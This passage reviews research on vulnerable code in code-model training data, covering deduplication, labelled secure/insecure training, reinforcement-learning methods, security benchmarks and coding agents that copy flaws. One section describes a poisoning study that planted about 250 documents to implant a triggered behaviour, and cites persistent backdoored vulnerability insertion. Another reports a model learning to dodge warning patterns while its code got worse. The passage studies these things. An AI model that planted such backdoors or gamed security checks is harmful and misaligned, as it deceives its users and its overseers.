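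Heavily edited copies may not join the group at all. Comparing every pair of files would take far too long, so deduplication software makes short fingerprints and looks for matches between them. In *UltraData-Code*, each file gets 255 numbers, divided into 17 bands of 15. Two files with similarity s match in at least one band with probability

P = 1 − (1 − s¹⁵)¹⁷

The probability that deduplication detects two files as near-duplicates is almost exactly 1 for the flawed and fixed versions, which have a similarity of 0.98. It falls to 79% at a similarity of 0.85 and 8% at 0.7, and some file types need two or three matching bands. The most heavily edited copies are therefore the most likely to survive as separate files, and an exact hash misses them too.

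Exact deduplication causes the same problem in a stronger form, and it was still the most common deduplication method for code models when *SantaCoder* (2023) surveyed them. It reduces the 90 identical copies to one file and the 40 older copies to four, but it may leave all 50 edited copies. In that case, an exact-hash filter that would have caught half of the 180 flawed copies before deduplication catches only one of the remaining 55 files.

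### Deleting a flawed file or replacing it

The order of filtering and deduplication also matters. Suppose near-deduplication keeps the framework's flawed copy, along with five heavily edited copies that it didn't group with the others. If the developers then use a hash filter to delete the framework's copy, the dataset has five flawed versions of `find_account` and no repaired one. Filtering first avoids this, because the repaired versions are still available when the software chooses which copy to keep. Better still, the software could keep the latest version of a file instead of the one with the most stars.

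Replacing the flawed file with a fixed version keeps the rest of its code in the training data. A library file may have hundreds of useful lines and a flaw in only ten. The fixed version also gives the model an example of the safe method, although for the simple Java bugs in the exposure study, exposure to the fix had much less effect than exposure to the bug.

Jahanshahi and Mockus recommend replacing old code with a newer version, but they note that the newer version occasionally has new bugs and may not be the latest, so the search may have to continue through several updates. Stopping at the first update can be harmful. For example, replacing the "vulnerable" Linux code with the 2019 fix would have put a mistake into the training data, since the developers later reverted that fix.

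The replacement may also be incompatible with the rest of the project. Each source-code training example for StarCoder2 was a whole repository, with its files in random order. If a payroll program contains an `accounts.py` from 2021 and the 2024 version replaces it, the rest of the program may call functions that no longer exist. A model could then learn calls that don't work. Copying only the changed lines would avoid most of these mismatches, but those lines may not fit a copy that its owner has edited. Deletion is often the only simple option for such copies.

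### How many leftover copies matter

How much the remaining copies matter depends on whether the concern is that a model will reproduce `accounts.py` or that it will write unsafe queries in general. Reproduction rises steeply with the number of copies. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. If the same relation held for `accounts.py`, reducing the flawed copies from 180 to 90 would make reproduction eight times rarer, and reducing them to 20 would make it more than 700 times rarer. By this estimate, even a mediocre filter could prevent most of the copying.

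But that experiment counted what models generated without a specific prompt. A programmer using a coding assistant often supplies the start of a file, which makes it easier for a model to reproduce the rest. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They found that the share of training text that models could complete word for word rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, with the size of the model and with the length of the prompt. With a logarithmic relation, cutting the number of copies from 180 to 20 helps much less than the first study suggests. Larger models may also reproduce text that appears only a few times in their training data.

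A model may train on a file several times even after deduplication removes the other copies. Lozhkov and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on the same data up to five times. Without deduplication, 180 copies of a file would mean up to 900 exposures. Near-deduplication therefore probably does more than any of the security filters to prevent the reproduction of widely copied flaws, even though it sometimes keeps the wrong version.

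The 20 or 45 remaining copies are too few to matter for unsafe queries in general, but they could still affect code specific to `ledgerlib`.

### Why planted documents are different

One recent result seems to imply that even a few flaws missed by a filter are dangerous. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted documents in the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to implant a hidden behaviour at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The planted text made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

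The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a rare phrase, called a trigger. The phrase appeared nowhere else, so all the examples of what follows it were planted, and adding more ordinary data did not dilute them. A leftover copy of `accounts.py` has no such trigger. Thousands of other examples of database queries, some safe and some unsafe, also affect what the model writes.

The figure of 250 is therefore not a threshold for ordinary vulnerable files. It also came from testing a simple behaviour in fairly small models, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The filters above would be a poor defence against files planted by an attacker, because those files have no CVE number or published fix. Removing the planted behaviour afterwards is also difficult. Jahanshahi and Mockus cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which further training did little to stop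 models from introducing vulnerabilities.

### Flaws disclosed after the data was collected

A filter based on known vulnerabilities can remove only those disclosed by the day it runs. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest rerunning it on each new version of World of Code, which would be easy to automate. But that helps only models trained afterward, because deleting a file from the dataset doesn't remove what an existing model has already learned from it.

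A model's training data is already months old when the model is released. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 with training data up to August 2025, a gap of seven months. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the gap was 13 months. People then use a model for months or years, while researchers keep disclosing new flaws.

Seo, Choi and colleagues (2025) give an example in *AutoPatch* using GPT-4o, an older model whose training data ended in October 2023. They asked it for a function to set up a compressed memory device in the Linux kernel, and its code kept a pointer to memory that the program had already released. This was the same flaw as CVE-2025-21671, which was published after the training data ended, so no filter could have used that record. But the model could have learned to avoid the flaw from earlier examples, because it is a well-known kind of mistake. A missing CVE record matters more when the flaw is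 peculiar to one library than when it belongs to a familiar weakness class.

Seo and colleagues propose checking the code after the model writes it. Their system compares the code with a database of recent vulnerabilities and asks a model to repair any match. It picked the right vulnerability in 90.4% of tests and patched 95.0% of the vulnerable code. Adding a new flaw to a database also costs much less than further training. They estimate that fine-tuning after every five new vulnerabilities would cost more than 50 times as much as their system.

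### Outdated library versions

The web shop that was slow to upgrade `ledgerlib` had only the line `ledgerlib==2.3.0` in its repository, but a model can learn from that line too. BigCode discarded most plain text files from The Stack v2 but kept those with "requirement" in their names, which is where Python developers usually list their dependencies. None of the filters for vulnerable source code would remove the line, because the file doesn't contain the flaw itself.

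In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to write the version of each library in a comment beside it. Between 37% and 56% of the resulting programs used at least one library version with a known vulnerability.

Those figures partly reflect how the researchers handled missing answers. When a model named no version, they substituted the latest release available in February 2026 and counted its vulnerabilities. The most common vulnerable release recorded was version 6.0.1 of the web framework Django, with 400 cases across all ten models. Django 6.0 did not exist until December 2025, after the training data of nearly all these models ended, so most of those 400 cases must come from substituted answers. The table shows the four models least affected by the substitution, which named a version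 for more than 90% of library uses.

| Model | Programs with a vulnerable version | Vulnerable programs that also installed and passed a type check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52% | 8% |

(Both columns are percentages of all 1,000 programs.)

The second column is a better guide to immediate danger, because a program that won't install can't be attacked. Many programs failed because their library versions were too old for the Python version in the test. MiniMax's figure is especially low because a third of its programs had syntax errors. But a developer might repair a failed program without changing the vulnerable version, so the true risk is somewhere between the two columns. The rates would be lower for ordinary Python code, because every task involved at least one library with a recorded vulnerability.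 A program that uses a vulnerable version may also never call the vulnerable function.

Training cutoffs don't explain most of these choices. Between 72% and 91% of the vulnerabilities, depending on the model, were public before the model's training data ended. Half of the versions GPT-5.4 named were at least 16 months older than its cutoff. The longest lag, 31 months for Qwen3.5, is less reliable because the researchers got the cutoff date by prompting the model, and the date it gave was only a month before its release.

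Wang and colleagues suggest that models tend to choose old versions because these have had more time to accumulate in documentation and dependency files. Their results fit this explanation, since 75% of the versions that models gave for the networking library `requests` were 2.31.0, although the library has had more than 50 releases. The researchers did not vary the training data, so the explanation remains an inference. If it's right, slow upgrades do affect models, because each project that keeps an old version number in its manifest adds another example of it.

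A dataset builder could delete the version numbers or update them, but updated numbers would soon be out of date too. Also, for 95% of the vulnerable versions, every release with the same major version number had at least one known flaw, although a later one might have had fewer.

Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying suitable versions from an outside source greatly reduced the number of vulnerable ones. An ordinary dependency scanner can also catch a vulnerable version once it's in a manifest.

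## Labelling insecure code and training against it instead of removing it

Developers can keep vulnerable files in the training data, label them as vulnerable, and train the model to avoid the mistakes in them. In 2021, Chen and colleagues suggested labelling code by quality, and other researchers have since tested several versions of the idea.

There are two main arguments for keeping the old `accounts.py`. A model that has never seen SQL injection may be worse at spotting or repairing it in someone else's code. A fix is also more informative beside the code it corrects, because the comparison shows which detail matters, while `name = ?` alone is just one more way to write a query.

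However, most vulnerable files in a training set have no label, so ordinary training makes the model more likely to produce each token of the old `accounts.py`, just as it would for a safe file. The case for keeping vulnerable code therefore applies to labelled code, while the case for removing it applies to unlabelled code. A developer could do both, deleting old copies from the pretraining data and using labelled ones later.

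### How SafeCoder trains on pairs

SafeCoder, the method introduced in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, trains a model on pairs of programs that do the same job, one secure and one not. To find pairs, its developers searched 145 million GitHub commits for small changes that looked like security fixes. They ran the static analyser CodeQL on the code before and after each change and kept the commits where the warnings disappeared. This left 1,211 fixes, which rebalancing and cleaning reduced to 465. Adding an older, hand-checked collection brought the total to 1,268 examples. A filter for known-vulnerable code would target the insecure half of each pair for deletion.

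SafeCoder trains on the two halves with different losses:

L_sec = −Σ mₜ log P(sₜ | instruction, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

L_vul = −Σ mₜ log(1 − P(vₜ | instruction, v₁, …, vₜ₋₁))

Here s and v are the tokens of the secure and the vulnerable program. The mask m is 1 for tokens that differ between the two programs and 0 for the rest, so the model learns only from the tokens that matter for security, which are about 9% of the total on average. Minimising the first loss makes the secure tokens more likely, and minimising the second makes the vulnerable ones less likely.

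In one of the pairs, the instruction asks for a function that generates an RSA key. The secure program contains `bits=2048` and the vulnerable one `bits=1024`, which is too short. Suppose each number is a single token, and that training changes the model's probabilities as follows:

| | P(2048) | P(1024) | L_sec | L_vul | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 2.12 |
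| After | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Ordinary training on the vulnerable program would instead raise the probability of 1024, because it lowers the loss on that token, −log P(1024). This loss would be 0.51 before the change and 3.00 after it. The same file can therefore make a model safer or less safe, depending on whether it has a label.

### What the insecure half contributes

SafeCoder's developers tested it on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Across 60 scenarios, the models wrote secure code 59% to 70% of the time after ordinary instruction tuning and 89% to 93% of the time with SafeCoder. The share of HumanEval problems they solved fell by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

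The developers also trained two of the models without the penalty on insecure tokens. This is the closest published test of whether the insecure examples are worth keeping.

| Share of secure code | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 62.9% | 69.9% |
| With the secure programs only | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| With the secure programs and the penalty | 92.1% | 90.9% |

(For Phi-2, the text of the paper implies 80.3% in the second row.) The secure programs alone produced most of the improvement for StarCoder-1B but less than half for Phi-2, so the labelled insecure code was clearly useful. Even the second row depends slightly on the insecure code, because the mask comes from comparing the secure and insecure versions. But both models had already been pretrained on unfiltered code, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a model trained only on code without flaws.

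The results are also less reliable because CodeQL both selected many of the training pairs and graded the output, much as Semgrep did in the filtering experiment. For weakness classes missing from its training data, SafeCoder raised the average share of secure code across four models only from 58% to 60%.

Later tests on newer models were much less favourable. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied SafeCoder to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The share of the model's code that passed CyberSecEval, a benchmark that checks for insecure patterns, rose from 62% to 68%. But the model's score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, fell from 80% to 62%. On CWEval, which tests whether code both works and resists attack, its combined score fell from 33% to 16%. The model had apparently learned to avoid patterns that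 trigger warnings while getting worse at writing programs.

Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method. They also seem to have applied SafeCoder to models that were already instruction-tuned, a use its developers said it did not cover. The high original scores therefore don't carry over to newer models, though SafeCoder might do better if its pairs were included in those models' first instruction tuning.

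### Rewarding secure output

Wu and colleagues' own method, SecCoderX, uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. They first trained a separate model with 8 billion parameters to detect vulnerable code, using collections of labelled real-world flaws. They then trained the coding model on 24,000 tasks likely to elicit vulnerable code, using the detector's output as part of the score.

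A reward for security alone would teach a model to write nothing, since an empty file has no vulnerabilities. SecCoderX therefore compares each answer with the one the model gave before training. A secure answer of about the same length, with 80% of the same structure, scores 7.6 points. An insecure answer of that length scores 2, and an empty one scores −3. This comparison is an easier substitute for running functional tests, but it assumes that the old answer worked.

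The labelled vulnerabilities improved the judge only when they came with explanations. Before training, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 58%. Training on labels alone lowered it to 54%. Training on labels with another model's reasoning about each flaw raised it to 63%, and further training with rewards raised it to 68%. This supports the argument that labelled flaws teach a model to recognise flaws, provided the training data also explains why the code is wrong. The coding model didn't have to imitate any of the vulnerable code.

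In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a coding model to find and repair real vulnerabilities, then rewarded it for secure output. Their method, SRCode, gives a bonus for each token that a second model identifies as part of a security measure, such as a bounds check. If the program still has a vulnerability, SRCode spreads a penalty over all its tokens.

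Practice at finding and repairing flaws helped Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write safer code. It raised the model's CyberSecEval pass rate from 62% to 69% before any training with rewards. The full method reached 75%, compared with 67% without the practice stage. On the C and C++ tasks in CWEval, the practice stage added only about 4 points (38.5% with it and 34.6% without).

### Teaching a model to think about security

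Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, used no examples of vulnerable code. They selected 1,327 ordinary programming problems whose solutions could contain a security flaw. They asked a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to list the weakness classes that might apply, write the code, and revise it. They then trained other models to produce the same reasoning from the problem alone, without the security instructions. Preparing the data and training a model with 32 billion parameters cost less than $100.

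One example in the paper is a function that welcomes a user to a website by name. The original model, QwQ 32B, inserted the name into the page unchanged, so an attacker could submit a name containing a malicious script. When told to write secure code, it only stripped spaces from the ends of the name. After training, it identified the risk and converted the special characters that would let a browser run the script.

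SecPI also worked on weakness classes missing from its training data, where SafeCoder had mostly failed. After training only on problems involving injection, QwQ wrote code that was both correct and secure 9.9% more often on memory-safety tasks. (A table in the paper gives 8.9.)

| Method | Model | CWEval, working and secure | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecPI | QwQ 32B | 48.2% → 62.2% | LiveCodeBench: between −6.8% and +2% across four models |
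| SecCoderX | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.9% → 34.3% | HumanEval+: 79.9% → 82.7% |
| SRCode | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | C and C++: 28.9% → 38.5%; Python: 45.0% → 54.2% | HumanEval Pro: 65.9% → 69.5% |

(SecCoderX's score gives partial credit for code that passes some of the functional tests.)

On BaxBench, where models write whole server applications and researchers attack them with real exploits, SecPI raised QwQ's score by only about 4 points, to 22%. Harder programs can fail in more ways, and a program's security counts only if the program works.

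SecPI does not show that vulnerable examples are unnecessary, because DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ must already have learned about cross-site scripting, most likely from code and security articles in their pretraining data. No published experiment appears to have pretrained a model without vulnerable code and tested how well it finds or repairs flaws, so the first argument for keeping such code remains untested in pretraining, where it matters most.

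### Comparing these gains with filtering

In an experiment by Improta and colleagues, filtering the fine-tuning data cut security warnings by 45% with almost no loss of correctness. For comparison, the table converts some of the other results into relative reductions in insecure output.

| Method | Model | Test | Fall in insecure output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering with Semgrep | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Ordinary Python functions | 45% |
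| SafeCoder | StarCoder-1B | 60 risky scenarios | 79% |
| SRCode | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CyberSecEval | 34% |
| SecCoderX | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Average of CyberSecEval and CWEval | 12% |

The rows come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In the filtering test, fewer than 1% of the functions had a security warning to begin with, whereas the other tests consist of tasks where a security flaw is likely. Later retests suggest that SafeCoder's figure would be far worse on CWEval.

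The methods differ clearly in how much data they need. The filtered training set still had over four million functions, while SafeCoder and SecPI each used roughly 1,300 security examples. A fair comparison would apply a filter, SafeCoder and SecPI separately to the same model and attack the resulting programs.

Further training may also undo some of the gain. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases*, fine-tuned two models on ordinary online comments containing no code. The rate of flagged security problems in the models' Python code rose by a relative 16%, and by 34% when the comments were toxic, although the code worked as well as before. Insecure output is therefore not always a sign of insecure code in the latest training data.

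### How often current models write insecure code

How often the strongest models in 2026 write working, secure code varies widely by benchmark. Kadam found that the best closed models did so for 73% to 75% of CWEval tasks and 56% to 59% of BaxBench tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that six leading models produced working code for 74% to 91% of tasks on the much harder LSCBench, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

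LSCBench has 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. In one, a model must write the part of a program that attaches a disk. The instructions describe what the command should do but include no warning that a user could insert commands of their own. The benchmark's developers deliberately favoured difficult cases, and every task centres on a place where a programmer had already made a mistake, so the 25.1% is not an estimate of how often everyday code is safe. The models also almost never handled flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as who may see a record, and cleaner training data would not tell them what that policy is.

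Newer models are generally safer. The security company Endor Labs tests coding agents on real-world tasks. *GPT 6 Astra on Codex the biggest Codex leap to date* (Compagna, 2026) reports that OpenAI's security pass rate rose from 20.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 34.1% with GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 36.9%. Across Kadam's 13 models, the ability to solve hard programming problems correlated almost perfectly with the BaxBench score (r = 0.97). But *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a comparison of model generations, found that the gap between working and secure code can persist because functional performance improves too. Google's newest models had not narrowed the gap significantly when allowed one attempt.

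The security firm Veracode uses simpler tasks, each testing for one of four flaws. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in the summer, the average pass rate was 56% and had not changed in four years. By October it was 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that nearly all the gain came from log injection, where an attacker plants false entries in a program's records. Pass rates for SQL injection and weak cryptography stayed near 84% and 87%, and the rate for cross-site scripting rose only from 15% to 18%.

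Models avoid SQL injection far more often than cross-site scripting, although both are common in public code. General exposure to insecure code may therefore not be the only cause. Perhaps most lessons and libraries include the safe way to query a database as standard, while the right defence against cross-site scripting depends on where in the page the text appears.

### Asking for secure code

None of the LSCBench or Veracode tasks mentioned security. Adding a security instruction is the easiest remedy, but it usually helps only a little. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five older models to write 50 programs each, with and without an instruction to follow security best practice. With the instruction, the vulnerable share fell from 64.8% (162 programs) to 60.8% (152 programs). It fell by 12 percentage points for Mistral Large and rose by 2 for Llama 3.3.

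Blain and Noiseux's company made the tool used to check the code, and the tool may have been too strict. Its mathematical proofs model a memory-size calculation with 32-bit numbers, but the paper's main example would not overflow on an ordinary 64-bit computer. If the tool flagged safe code in both conditions, the measured benefit of the instruction would be too small.

An instruction can also make code less likely to work. When Wang and colleagues added one, scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems, fell by 4.1% for o4-mini and 6.2% for o3. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of prompt with fine-tuning on secure code. Every approach eliminated SQL injection, but some repairs introduced new weaknesses, often because the added checks on user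 input were faulty. Fine-tuning worked best, but its training examples were secure answers to the same ten scenarios used in the test, so it may do much worse on new tasks.

Models often recognise a flaw they have just written. Blain and Noiseux gave models 89 of their own vulnerable programs to review, and they identified the problem in 70 (79%). But the test included only vulnerable programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Models often flag safe code too. In the tests of SecCoderX's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 88% of the vulnerable samples, but nearly half of its warnings were false. Even so, these results weaken the argument that a model must see flaws to avoid them. Many models can already identify flaws but don't use that ability while writing code. SecPI tries to solve this problem.

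### Secure and insecure examples in the prompt

In December 2025, Wu, Li and colleagues tested whether models write safer code when shown a secure example. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, either the vulnerable or the patched version of 200 functions that had once contained a known flaw, and asked for new code based on it. The models wrote vulnerable code 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points more often after a vulnerable example, from a baseline of 45%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

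The test was too small to establish the researchers' conclusion that models resist learning vulnerabilities from a single example. With 200 functions in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. The paper reports that, for the average model, 48 functions led to a flaw only after the vulnerable example and 31 only after the patched one. That difference is about 8 points, larger than the reported maximum of 5.5, so the figures can't all measure the same thing. If the 8-point difference is right, the vulnerable examples did have an effect.

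A more recent study, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), found that existing code in a project clearly affects the security of new code. It tested coding agents, which explore a project's files by themselves before writing. The researchers varied only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project, then ran real attacks on what the agents wrote. In 96 tasks that involved writing a new web application, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure code by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours, while secure ones raised it.

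The effect was ten times larger in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when a similar function elsewhere lacked its safety check. These functions were close templates for the missing code, whereas the neighbouring web applications did a different job. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but every agent tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse when the check was missing.

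Agents copied more flaws when told to match the existing style and fewer when told to be careful about security, but neither instruction eliminated the copying. On review, they recognised 69.9% of the flaws they had introduced. When asked to explain their choices, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed other code in the project.

An unpatched project can therefore affect a model's output without being in its training data. If an agent works on the payroll program, it may read the old `accounts.py` and write its next database query the same way, even if the model's developers had removed every copy of that file before training. Patching the project would remove that example for every agent that works on it later.
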